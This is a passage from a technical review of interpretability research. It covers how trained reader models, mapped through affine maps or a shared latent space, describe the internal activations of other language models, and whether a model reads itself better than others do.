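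They did fit an affine map for Patchscopes, which doesn't train the reader. With the map, Ministral scored between 0.00 and 0.14 on the same tasks. But Llama scored only 0.04 to 0.22 when it read its own activations with Patchscopes, so the test was weak evidence of whether the map worked. They did not test a translation map with a trained reader, a combination that *Universal Activation Verbalizer* and the shared interface of Kim and colleagues both provide.

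### Do separately trained models share enough structure?

A linear map can rotate, stretch and flatten a space, but it can't rearrange the contents arbitrarily. It can therefore translate one model's activations into another's only if the two models already organise their activations in roughly the same way.

The oldest evidence comes from model stitching, which uses a learned affine map to connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, trace the method to Lenc and Vedaldi (2015), who stitched together two image classifiers trained on different datasets without losing much performance. Bansal and colleagues (2021) later stitched networks with different training objectives.

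Huh and colleagues proposed that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they improve. To compare two models, they found each input's nearest neighbours in each model's representations and measured how much the two sets overlapped. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones had more similar representations. Better language models were also more similar to vision models when the language models processed captions and the vision models processed the matching pictures.

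Such measures compare relationships within each model, so rotating one model's activations doesn't change the score. The two models in the toy example would score as perfectly similar, even though a reader built for one misreads everything in the other. A high score is a reason to look for a map between two models, but finding one still requires paired activations.

Some of the reported convergence was a statistical artefact. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that using wider vectors, or picking the best match from more layers, can raise similarity scores even between unrelated data. They estimated this effect by shuffling the pairs, then corrected for it. The correction reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common measure of overall geometry, but the correlation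 stayed at about 0.85 when they compared nearest neighbours.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the claim that only local neighbourhoods converge. The researchers connected all the samples in each model by the shortest possible network of links. They found that the links increasingly agreed between models, although their lengths agreed much less. So models seem to converge more on which things are related than on how far apart they are. This suggests that a pure rotation, which preserves all distances, won't be enough, but a general linear map could absorb some of the difference by stretching. Both studies compared language models with vision or video models, and two language models reading the same text should be easier to match.

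Direct tests on language models are fairly encouraging. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) reports least-squares maps between every ordered pair of five models. Using the mapped final-layer vector to find the matching text among 32 candidates succeeded 70 to 97% of the time, depending on the pair, compared with 3% by chance. The best map was between SmolLM2, a transformer, and Mamba, which has a different architecture.

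In a harder test, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, mapped activations between the middle layers of a smaller and a larger model from the same family, then used the second model's remaining layers to predict the next token. GPT-2 small has a prediction loss of 3.07 and GPT-2 medium 2.77, where lower is better. Starting in the small model and finishing in the medium one gave 3.08, so the map lost very little of what the small model had computed. Results were worse for Gemma 2. Going from the 2B model to the 9B gave 3.28, compared with 2.52 for the 2B model alone.

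Tools for working with activations also transferred, though not always. A probe trained on a smaller Pythia model and transferred to a larger one through the map was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model. Steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its activations, had mixed results. Those that made Gemma answer in another language worked well after transfer for some languages and poorly for others. Kim and colleagues say that Oozeer and colleagues (2025) transferred safety interventions with maps between pairs of models, but also cite that work as evidence that some models are difficult to align.

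Gorbett and Jana found much narrower limits across model families. They mapped one model's final vectors into another's space and used the second model's output head, its last matrix, to choose each token. With Qwen2.5-7B's vectors and Llama-3-8B's head, the combination answered 68% of 100 exam questions correctly. Qwen alone got 70% and Llama alone 58%, so the mapped vectors carried Qwen's answers, and the output didn't just reflect tendencies in Llama's head. The reverse combination got 48%.

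Open-ended text was harder. AI judges rated the quality of the most successful pairs at about 4 to 5 out of 10, compared with about 7 for Llama alone. Among pairs of larger models, quality correlated closely with agreement between tokenizers (0.90). Other factors also mattered, since a map from Mistral-Nemo to Qwen2.5-14B scored 4.1 and the reverse map scored 1.9 with the same two tokenizers. Small models did badly as senders even when the tokenizers were identical.

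Gorbett and Jana's maps between Qwen and Llama worked at the last layer and, in one direction, the layer before it. At a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the models, accuracy was zero. This is their most worrying result for activation readers, which mostly use middle layers. Gorbett and Jana conclude that the models share the geometry of their outputs but not their internal reasoning.

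The test does not fully support that conclusion. It sent the mapped middle-layer vectors straight to the output head, skipping the later layers that would normally process them, and a model's own middle-layer vectors often decode badly that way too. Chen and colleagues let those layers run and got sensible predictions from the middle of the model, though only within model families. Tokenizer agreement may also matter less for a reader model that answers questions in free text than for an output head that predicts the next token.

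Other evidence suggests that the middle layers are a good place to look. In *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026), two transformers trained separately on different languages were most similar in their middle layers. Kim and colleagues fitted linear maps from the middle layers of various models to a fixed Llama model and tested whether the mapped vector could identify the right text among 4,096. Every model scored either at least 90% or at most 5%. Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2, Falcon3 and OLMo-2 were among the high scorers, so a good map can exist between the middle layers of models from different families, but not for every pair.

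### Similar vectors that the receiving model cannot use

Even if a map produces vectors very similar to the receiving model's own activations, that model may not be able to use them. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) mapped activations from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. The mapped vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the larger model's own activations, where 1 means the same direction. Zhang and Xin then inserted the mapped vectors two-thirds of the way through the larger model while it answered multi-step reasoning questions.

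Pythia-410M alone answered 8.8% of the questions correctly. Adding a small amount of the mapped vectors gave 9.3%, which is within the margin of error, and replacing the model's own vectors with them reduced accuracy to 0.3%. The mapped vectors had an average length of only 0.85, compared with 68.7 for the model's own, because the map had been fitted to vectors scaled to length 1. Rescaling them to the right length raised accuracy only to 0.8%. Putting the model's own vectors back through the insertion code changed nothing, so the code did not cause the drop.

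A similarity of 0.97 still leaves an error of about a quarter of the vector's length, and that error may fall in the components that matter most. For example, the vectors $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have a similarity of 0.98. If the first number is large for every text and only the second distinguishes one text from another, a map that produces one vector instead of the other gets the sign of the important number wrong. This kind of error may have occurred here, although Zhang and Xin conclude only that some error in direction or distribution remains.

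The experiment also had little chance of showing a benefit. The larger model already had the full question and context, the sender was the weaker model, and accuracy was already under 10%. The damage from replacement is more informative, but it doesn't occur with every map. Chen and colleagues also replaced whole vectors, using maps fitted to activations at their natural scale, and the receiving models kept working.

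An activation reader has an advantage over both of these receivers, which were frozen and had to continue another model's computation. It only has to answer questions about the vector, and it can train on mapped vectors until it answers well. Zhang and Xin similarly recommend that future work train for what the receiver can use, not just for similarity. Such training can compensate for errors that follow a pattern, but it can't restore information that the map has lost.

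## Can one separate decoder be fitted to many target models?

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* trains its decoder, usually Qwen3-4B, on translated activations. The decoder answers questions about activations from Llama, Gemma and Yi models, using a separate translation map for each target. Kim and colleagues instead leave an existing reader unchanged, and their Universal Activation Bus translates other models' activations into the kind that reader already handles.

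### One activation becomes 64 soft tokens

A language model normally looks up each input token in a table of vectors, one for each token in its vocabulary. A soft token is a vector that enters the model at the same place but doesn't come from the table. It doesn't have to match any word, so training can adjust it freely.

By default, *Universal Activation Verbalizer* uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the target and Qwen3-4B as the decoder. The map takes one activation from the target, the 4,096 numbers at the last token after layer 27, and turns it into 64 soft tokens of 2,560 numbers each, to match Qwen's width. Qwen reads these soft tokens followed by the question, then writes an answer.

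The map first multiplies the activation by a matrix to get eight context vectors, $c_1$ to $c_8$. It also has 64 learned query vectors, one for each soft token, which are the same for every activation. Each query $q_i$ collects information from the context vectors through attention:

$$q_i' = q_i + W_o\sum_{j=1}^{8} a_{ij}\,W_v c_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_q q_i)\cdot(W_k c_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

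The softmax makes the eight weights positive and makes them sum to 1, so each soft token gets its own weighted average of the eight vectors. A small neural network then processes each result, and the whole step runs a second time. The formula leaves out some rescaling and the split of the attention into eight parallel heads. The map has about 241 million trainable parameters.

The 64 soft tokens contain 40 times as many numbers as the activation. They can't hold more information, but they spread it over many positions, which is how a language model normally receives text. With a simpler kind of map, though, 128 soft tokens gave a worse result than 8, 16 or 64.

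### Training the map, then the decoder

Training has two stages. In the first, Qwen's weights stay fixed and only the map changes. Qwen receives the soft tokens and the prompt "What does this representation encode?", and has to reproduce the text that the target had read. For a text of $n$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ and soft tokens $z_1, \dots, z_{64}$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p\,(t_j \mid z_1,\dots,z_{64},\,t_1,\dots,t_{j-1}).$$

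Since Qwen is not modified, the map has to produce soft tokens that Qwen can already use. The training set for this stage has about 357,000 short texts, including the openings of Wikipedia articles, news items, scientific abstracts, tweets and requests to chatbots.

The second stage trains the map together with a rank-64 LoRA adapter on Qwen, using about 950,000 questions and answers that Qwen3-14B wrote from the texts. Questions about Wikipedia passages had to use "this person" or "this place" so that the name wouldn't give the answer away. A typical question is who directed "this work" (Paul Cox). Every answer comes from the target's input, so the scores measure how much of that input a reader can recover and provide little evidence about what the target added. All the scores were lower without the first stage.

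In the standard mode, each target gets its own LoRA and its own map, so different targets share only the original Qwen weights. The transfer mode comes closer to one decoder for many models because it keeps a LoRA learned with one target and trains only a new map for the next.

### How close the separate decoder comes to self-reading

The main metric is BERTScore, which compares an answer with a reference answer by meaning. A language model turns each token of both texts into a vector that depends on its context. For every token $x_i$ in the answer, the metric finds the most similar token in the reference, and the average similarity is the precision $P$. Matching in the other direction gives the recall $R$:

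$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j \cos(x_i, y_j), \qquad R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_i \cos(x_i, y_j).$$

The score is $2PR/(P+R)$. Some systems score below zero, so the published figures have presumably been rescaled to give two unrelated sentences a score of roughly zero.

On Llama-3.1-8B activations, the trained readers all scored within a narrow range:

| Reader | Classification | Facts | Summaries | Overall |
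|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself, with a map | 0.356 | 0.421 | 0.317 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3-4B, LoRA trained for Llama | 0.353 | 0.402 | 0.319 | 0.369 |
| Qwen3-4B, LoRA transferred | 0.321 | 0.381 | 0.308 | 0.346 |
| LatentQA (self-reading) | 0.348 | 0.408 | 0.317 | 0.370 |
| Activation Oracle (self-reading) | 0.344 | 0.397 | 0.312 | 0.362 |

Patchscopes and SelfIE, which involve no training, scored −0.147 and −0.136.

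*Universal Activation Verbalizer* uses a paired bootstrap to test whether the difference of 0.010 between Llama and Qwen3-4B could be chance. This method repeatedly draws 1,500 questions at random from the 1,500 in the test, allowing repeats, and averages the difference between the two readers each time. The middle 95% of those averages ran from just below zero to 0.020. On ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences, the interval was 0.002 to 0.022, a small but detectable advantage for self-reading. For Gemma-3-4B, both intervals included zero, and Qwen was slightly ahead on BERTScore. These intervals account only for the choice of test questions, and retraining either reader could also shift the difference.

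A smaller model from another developer read Llama's activations almost as well as Llama did. The gap is far smaller than the one between the Llama and Ministral readers in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, which used no map to translate between the two models. The remaining gap is mostly in the factual questions, where a small translation error can turn one name into another.

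Sharing the LoRA, which had learned to read Qwen3-4B's own activations, lowered the score more, from 0.369 to 0.346, though there is no interval for this difference. In the other direction, a LoRA trained with Llama as the target and reused for Qwen3-4B's activations scored 0.347, compared with 0.344 for full training. This comparison somewhat favors the transferred LoRA, because the fully trained version used an older recipe with a lower LoRA rank.

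A shared LoRA also makes it harder to teach the reader new tasks later. When a reader trained on classification and summaries was then trained only on facts, its factual score rose from 0.143 to 0.366, but its score on the original tasks fell from 0.314 to 0.195. Training on all the tasks together gave 0.361 on facts and 0.314 on the original tasks. If several targets depended on one LoRA, further training would affect all of them, and their maps would probably need retraining.

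### How good the answers are

All these readers are fairly inaccurate, so matching self-reading is a modest achievement. A paraphrase of the correct answer can get a high BERTScore, but so can a wrong answer of the right kind. In one example, the reader was asked about Strom Thurmond's political affiliation in 1960 and answered "Republican", although according to the text he had won the Democratic primary.

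Two AI judges therefore compared a sample of 50 answers per task with the original texts. For factual questions, they found the topic at least partly right in 64 to 70% of answers and the details in only 24 to 30%. Summaries were much less accurate, at 8 to 16% for the topic and 4 to 6% for the details. When one text reported that Syria was withdrawing security forces from parts of Lebanon, the reader described Lebanese forces moving into a refugee camp to keep Palestinians out.

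A reader could also get some answers right without using the activation, because the question narrows the possible answers and the training answers follow regular patterns. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* tests this by removing or scrambling parts of the system. Qwen with no activation, no map and no LoRA did badly, especially on facts, and adding a map with random weights didn't help. The trained first-stage map helped a little.

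The most informative control keeps the trained LoRA but removes the soft tokens. Without access to the activation, this reader still improved considerably on classification questions because it had learned what such answers usually look like. It remained weak on facts and summaries, which depend more on the particular text. Another control was trained on activations from one text paired with target answers from another, so it got the same practice but no usable signal. The full system beat all of these variants on facts and summaries. Its factual scores are therefore good evidence that the translated activation carries information, much stronger than the nearly equal classification scores in the table.

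### Larger decoders and larger targets

A separate decoder can be any size. With Llama's activations held fixed, larger Qwen3 decoders had lower loss on held-out answers: 1.92 with 0.6 billion parameters, 1.64 with 4 billion, 1.56 with 8 billion and 1.51 with 14 billion. The drop from 1.92 to 1.51 is like choosing among 4.5 equally likely tokens at each step instead of 6.8. BERTScore rose from 0.323 to 0.388 over the same range, but was almost the same for the 4B and 8B decoders (0.369 and 0.368). The 8B decoder was slightly better than the 4B one on the three measures of word and character overlap.

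Some of the improvement in loss may come from larger models being better at predicting the wording of answers. But classification hardly changed with size, while facts and summaries, the tasks on which the activation matters most, gained the most from the 14B decoder. The 14B decoder's 0.388 is also above Llama's 0.379 on its own activations, but the 0.009 difference has no confidence interval, so it doesn't establish that the larger model reads Llama's activations better than Llama does.

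The target can be much larger than the decoder. Qwen3-4B scored 0.377 on activations from Yi-1.5-34B, compared with 0.369 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.355 on Gemma-3-12B. The activations can be saved in advance, so the target doesn't have to be in memory during training. This more than halved the GPU time compared with having Gemma-3-12B read its own activations.

The experiments cover only texts of up to 64 tokens, and the reader receives a single activation from each. Nobody has shown that the method can recover much from the activations of a long conversation. Each map also works for only one layer of one target, so an auditor comparing ten layers in each of three models would have to train 30 maps.

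### Rewarding better reconstructions

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) keeps the translation map but changes the reader's task. The reader reconstructs the target's text from the activation without being given the question. A separate model, Qwen3-32B, then answers the question from that reconstruction alone. If the answer is wrong, a person can inspect the reconstruction to find out whether the reader misread the activation or Qwen3-32B misunderstood the text.

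After ordinary training, the reader writes eight reconstructions of each activation. Qwen3-32B scores how well each one preserves the main idea and a specific detail, and a simple rule scores how closely its names and numbers match those in the original. Direct preference optimisation then trains the reader to make the higher-scoring reconstructions more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely.

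*Universal Activation Verbalizer* compares self-reading with a separate Qwen3-4B decoder, using scores from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1-8B, the older method gave 0.492 for self-reading and 0.439 for Qwen3-4B. After four rounds of preference training, self-reading reached 0.608 and Qwen3-4B reached 0.624. On Mistral-Small-24B, which is six times the decoder's size, Qwen3-4B reached 0.638 and self-reading 0.587. A separate decoder's initial disadvantage evidently isn't permanent, and the training objective affected scores more here than the choice of reader.

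Part of the gain may come from optimising for a particular judge, since Qwen3-32B provided both the training rewards and the test scores. The outputs also became more repetitive after preference training. The share of Qwen3-4B's reconstructions of Llama's texts in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats rose from 1.5% to 37%. For Llama reading itself, the share rose from 0.6% to 28%.

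### A shared space instead of a map for each pair

A map from every model to every other adds up quickly. Six models would need 30 maps, one for each direction between each pair. Kim and colleagues give each model only two, one into a shared space of 3,072 dimensions and one back out. If $E_A$ takes model A's activations into the shared space and $D_B$ takes shared vectors out to model B, then

$$\tilde h_B = D_B\big(E_A(h_A)\big)$$

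is the translation of A's activation $h_A$ into B's coordinates.

The input mapping standardises the activation, multiplies it by a matrix and passes it through a small neural network shared by all the models. The output mapping applies a second shared network and another matrix, then reverses the standardisation to restore the scale of model B's activations. Only the standardisation and the two matrices are specific to each model.

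Kim and colleagues fitted the shared space to the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B, using 1.42 million matched text positions. The training loss combines three requirements:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{self}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}}.$$

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing a model's activation after mapping it into the shared space and back. The second penalises the difference between an activation mapped through the shared space into a different model and that model's own activation on the same text. The third pulls the shared-space vectors for the same text together and pushes those for different texts apart.

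After that, the shared space stays fixed. A new model needs only its own standardisation and two matrices, which are trained to reproduce its activations and to place each text where the four original models place it on average. Fitting them takes unlabelled text but no questions or answers. With 10,000 positions, OLMo-2-7B's shared vectors matched the correct text in another model 99.6% of the time.

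### Using an existing reader unchanged

Kim and colleagues also connected Qwen2.5-7B to the shared space. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already released a natural language autoencoder for that model. A Llama activation could then be translated through the shared space into a Qwen2.5-7B layer-20 activation and fed to the autoencoder's reader, which had never been trained on translated activations.

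To test the descriptions, they used texts from nine categories, such as mathematics, refusal, toxicity and sentiment. They trained a simple classifier to recognise a text's category from the words in descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's own activations, then applied it to descriptions of the other models' activations. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

| Source of the activation | Category recovered | Similarity of the rebuilt activation |
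|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (no translation) | 95.3% | 0.866 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 94.4% | 0.824 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 91.1% | 0.827 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.2% | 0.820 |
| Falcon3-3B | 88.2% | 0.820 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 84.9% | 0.848 |

The last column gives the cosine similarity between the activation that the autoencoder rebuilds from the description and Qwen2.5-7B's real activation on the same text. The rebuilt activation's similarity to a real activation from a different text was only about 0.33, so the descriptions contain information about the particular input.

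The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. The same kind of classifier, trained and tested on the original texts, was right only 79.6% of the time. The descriptions can't contain more information about the texts than the texts themselves, but the reader's more uniform vocabulary makes the categories easier to tell apart. The categories are also coarse. The sycophancy texts all come from one test, and the classifier recognised them every time for every model, but recognising a type of prompt is much easier than detecting that a model is flattering its user.

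The classifier recognised only 6% of OLMo's sentiment texts, but 86 to 100% of the texts in each other category. A probe in the shared space could still find the sentiment, so the information was lost either in translation from that space to Qwen or in the description. OLMo also had the highest similarity of all the translated models, which shows that reconstruction can be good on average and still lose nearly all of one category.

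Details vary even when the category is right. For one medical text, the description from Qwen's own activation mentioned cancer and a prevention trial. The descriptions from translated activations mentioned a landmark study on ageing and cancer (Llama), prostate-cancer imaging (SmolLM2) and a debate about cancer and diet (OLMo). The reader's descriptions of its own model's activations often contain made-up details too, so translation is not the only possible cause.

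*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested an unchanged reader much larger than the targets. The reader, a fine-tuned Gemma-3-27B, explains features from a sparse autoencoder, a learned dictionary of directions each meant to stand for one concept. A single affine map, fitted on unlabelled text, converted directions from smaller Gemma models into the reader's space. On one set of 1,000 features from the 1B model, the large reader's explanations agreed with reference explanations 17.4% of the time, versus 14.7% for a reader built from the 1B model itself. For the 4B model, the large reader did worse than one built from the 4B model, at 32.1% versus 39.4%.

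The large reader had trained on twice as many explanations as the small ones, and the three models share a tokenizer. Even with these advantages, the large reader beat self-reading only where self-reading was very poor. Translation may be unnecessary for a lightly fine-tuned variant of the reader's original model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reused autoencoders on such variants without retraining, and reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest of the four models tested.

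### A Llama activation in Qwen's upper layers

Kim and colleagues also tested whether a translated activation can replace the receiving model's own. They gave Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B the same text, translated Llama's activation at the last token, and replaced Qwen's activation with it halfway through its layers. Qwen's upper layers then predicted the next token.

For the prompt "If someone asks which AI model I am, the correct answer is", Llama's output alone was that it was a human being, not an AI model, and Qwen's was that it was Qwen. Combining Llama's activation with Qwen's upper layers also gave the answer Qwen. Combining Qwen's activation with Llama's upper layers gave an output that began like Llama's, with "I am not an AI model", and then identified itself as a language model.

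The pattern held over 1,000 texts. Llama and Qwen on their own predicted the same next token 67% of the time. When Qwen's upper layers received Llama's translated activation, the prediction matched Qwen's own 87% of the time and Llama's 68%. Qwen probably did not ignore the translated vector, because replacing Qwen's activation with zeros raised its prediction loss by 6.8, while the translated activation raised it by only 0.05. The vector evidently carried the information Qwen needed about the text, unlike in the Pythia experiment by Zhang and Xin, where replacement ruined the receiving model's answers.

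However, the test favours the receiving model, because only the last token's vector came from Llama and Qwen's later layers could still use Qwen's own vectors for every earlier token. The test therefore can't show whether Llama's self-description was lost when the vector was translated or overridden by Qwen's later layers.

### Which models can share a decoder?

Kim and colleagues included a model in the shared space only if it passed their text-matching test with a linear map to Llama-3.2-3B. Scores were either above 90% or below 5%. Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B, Yi-1.5-6B, Phi-3.5-mini and Apertus-8B all failed. Using Qwen instead of Llama as the reference divided the models the same way.

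Another model may still be able to read the activations of a model that fails the screening. Gemma-3-4B scored 1.0% in the screening, yet the Qwen3-4B decoder in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* read Gemma-3-4B's activations about as well as Gemma read its own. That decoder used a nonlinear map, and both the map and the decoder were trained to answer questions. The screening allowed only a linear map that had to reproduce another model's activations. Zhao and colleagues likewise got good results from a Mistral model with a Qwen decoder, though a different Mistral model had failed the screening.

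Wide models that pass can still lose information in the shared space. Mapping activations into that space and back preserved 98 to 99% of their variance for the four original models, whose activation vectors have at most 3,072 numbers. The figure was 73% for OLMo, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, and 59% for Qwen3-14B. Differences between model families may contribute, but a shared space built around small models is probably too narrow for much larger ones.

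Both systems also take activations from one layer at a time, which may discard useful information. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) trained maps between 42 pairs of models that could draw on every layer of the sending model. The maps typically combined a band of neighbouring layers to predict each layer of the receiving model. For models of similar size, this raised a retrieval score to 0.83, from 0.73 when layers were paired one to one. The pairs included a Gemma model, but each pair needed its own map. Nobody has yet combined several layers with a decoder that serves many targets.

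## Does a model read itself better than a stronger model reads it?

In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, a Qwen decoder read Llama's activations almost as well as Llama did. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Belinda Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared a similar pair of models, and on one test Llama did more than twice as well as the other model. The paper tested the privileged access hypothesis, that a model trained to explain its own internal computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. Barez and colleagues count this among four core hypotheses in research on model internals. (Millicent Li, who led the Ministral experiment, is a different researcher from Belinda Li.)

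### Describing the features of Llama-3.1-8B

The target model, Llama-3.1-8B, has a public sparse autoencoder for each layer, with a dictionary of about 131,000 concept directions. The website Neuronpedia has a short machine-written description of each direction, such as "city names". Li and colleagues trained several models to produce these descriptions. Each of these models received a direction as a vector at its embedding layer, with a question such as "What does ? mean at layer 12?", and learned to output the description.

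They tested the readers on 1,550 directions held out from training and on two kinds of vector that were not in the training data. One was whole activations from web text, and the other was the difference between the target's activations on two sentences with different subjects, such as Paris and Rome.

No reference descriptions exist for whole activations, so they used a simulator score, which measures how well a description predicts the target's activations on other text. For a vector $v$ and a text $x$, the true pattern is the dot product of $v$ with the target's activation $h_t$ at each token $t$. A separate language model, the simulator, receives the text and the description $E$, and predicts this pattern as $\hat a_t$. The score is the average correlation between the two patterns, times 100:

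$$100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{corr}_t\big(h_t(x)\cdot v,\ \hat a_t(x,E)\big)\Big].$$

Suppose the true values for "We flew from Paris to Tokyo" are 0, 0, 0, 5, 0, 6. Given the description "city names", the simulator might predict 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 4, which has a correlation of 0.99 with the true values. Given "verbs of travel", it might predict 0, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, which has a correlation of −0.31. Real scores are much lower than 99; for example, Neuronpedia's own descriptions score 43.3 on the held-out features.

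| Reader | Held-out features, AI judge | Held-out features, simulator | Whole activations | Activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself, LoRA | 76.0 | 45.6 | 50.6 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B itself, full fine-tuning | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
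| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| SelfIE (no training) | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

The first column of scores comes from an AI judge that compared each description with Neuronpedia's. The nearest-neighbour method finds the most similar feature in the training set and copies its description.

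A LoRA adapter did as well as full fine-tuning, so on this task a self-reader can share the target's stored weights without performing worse. On the simulator measure, Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions of its own features also scored slightly higher than Neuronpedia's. Many of Neuronpedia's descriptions are poor. When Li and colleagues examined 100 outputs that the judge had scored zero, they attributed 43.5% of the failures to bad reference descriptions and 27% to clear mistakes by the reader model.

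The comparison with stronger models depends heavily on the kind of vector. Llama-3.1-70B is almost nine times the size of the target Llama model, and with an aligned projection it described held-out features about as well as the target did. On whole activations, it scored 33.8 and the target scored 50.6. Qwen3-8B was moderately worse than the target on held-out features, but on whole activations it did worse than copying the nearest training description.

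Llama also needed much less training data. With 1,024 features per layer, 0.8% of the full training set, it reached 89% of its final score on whole activations. Qwen reached 46% of its own, lower final score, and the nearest-neighbour method reached 55% of its own. On held-out features, Llama reached 71% of its final score on one measure and 80% on the other, compared with 35% and 24% for Qwen. Llama had part of this lead before any training. On whole activations, SelfIE scores 43.3 without training when the best of five injection strengths is used, and 89% of Llama's final score is about 44.

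### Access to oneself, or similar coordinates?

Llama might do better because it has some special access to its own computations, or because the vectors arrive in coordinates it already uses. The results for Llama-3-8B, the previous version of the target, favour the second explanation. It has the same architecture as the target and very similar training. With full fine-tuning, it scored 49.3 on whole activations, compared with 49.7 for the target itself. It has no access to the target's computations beyond the vector that every reader receives, but it uses nearly the same coordinates, since its activations have an average similarity of 97% with the target's on the same text.

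The results with the 70B model support the same conclusion. Its vectors are twice as wide as the target's, so a matrix called the projection converts the target's vectors to that width. Li and colleagues either started this matrix from random numbers or first fitted it to map the target's activations close to the 70B model's own activations on the same text. With the same reader and training descriptions, the fitted version scored 2.7 times as high on whole activations. The training method may also have handicapped the random version. Li and colleagues trained the 70B model with LoRA and also limited the projection to low-rank updates, so training probably could not correct most of a random matrix.

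Readers more similar to the target scored higher on whole activations. Similarity was 97% for Llama-3-8B, 85% for the instruction-tuned version, 21% for the aligned 70B model and 0.1% for Qwen. The figure for Qwen compares raw coordinates, so even a rotated copy of the target could have a similarity near zero. It therefore shows that Qwen uses different coordinates, which doesn't mean Qwen organises information differently.

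In a smaller experiment with Gemma-2-9B as the target, the best reader was its instruction-tuned version. The AI judge gave that version 57.1 on the target's held-out features, compared with 43.5 for Gemma-2-9B itself and 34.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. Presumably, instruction tuning improved Gemma's ability at the task enough to outweigh any small change in its coordinates. For feature descriptions, the evidence therefore supports a weaker hypothesis than the original one, that a model and its close relatives read the model's activations better than unrelated models do.

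### Why *Universal Activation Verbalizer* found such a small gap

If different coordinates cause most of the gap, a good translation map should close most of it. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* uses a better map than the one Li and colleagues gave Qwen, but the two experiments also differ in other ways. No study has varied these differences one at a time, so what follows is inference.

The most important difference between the studies is probably whether the tests resembled the training data. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* trains and tests its decoder on whole activations. The closest equivalent in Li and colleagues' work is the test on held-out features, where Qwen's simulator score was only about 10% below that of the fully fine-tuned Llama. On whole activations, which were new to both readers, it was 58% below. The Ministral reader also did adequately only on the kind of question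 it had trained on. Separate decoders may be able to learn almost any reading task with enough examples, but they may generalise from it less well than self-readers do.

The map may be one reason. Li and colleagues describe a single matrix for each layer, initialized randomly and trained only on feature descriptions. (They list Qwen3-8B among the readers that needed one because its width differs from the target's, but their appendix gives both models a width of 4,096.) This training fits the matrix to the features in the training set but doesn't ensure that it translates other vectors correctly. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* first trains its map to reproduce whole texts from activations, which requires preserving much more of the vector, and gives the decoder 64 soft tokens.

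*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. In its setup, a model reads its own vectors, and training changes only how they enter the model. A full-matrix version trained on vectors from Wikipedia topics worked best on that kind of vector. On sparse-autoencoder features, which it had not been trained on, its descriptions succeeded in 22% and 32% of cases on two test sets. A much simpler version, which only rescales the vector and adds a constant vector, reached 39% and 47%. The full matrix had evidently overfitted its training vectors. The simple version is enough for a self-reader because its vectors need little conversion, whereas a reader from another model family needs a full matrix or something more complex.

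The amount of data probably contributed too. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* uses about 950,000 questions to train a map for one layer, while Li and colleagues trained each projection on at most about 131,000 features. Qwen improved slowly with small training sets, which suggests that a separate decoder benefits more from extra data. But more feature descriptions would not necessarily have helped the decoder read whole activations.

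The questions also differ. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* uses questions about the input text, so any reader that recovers the gist of the text has a good chance of answering them. The simulator score tests whether a description predicts how the target's activations line up with a particular direction, which depends on how the target arranges its activation space. Questions about what the target would do depend on the target even more.

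### Predicting what the target will do

Li and colleagues tested two questions of this kind, one of which uses activation patching. The target processes a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" with a list of possible answers, but the experimenters replace its activations at one token, over a block of eight or nine layers, with those from "Rome is the capital of". The reader receives the text, the average of the inserted vectors and their location, and must predict whether the target's answer changes and, if so, to what.

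In input ablation, the target answers a multiple-choice question with a hint attached, such as "Hint: The answer is B". The reader receives only the text, with no activations, and has to predict what the target would answer without the hint.

Each model read both itself and the other. The table gives the share of predictions that were entirely correct. For input ablation, "Llama" means the instruction-tuned version.

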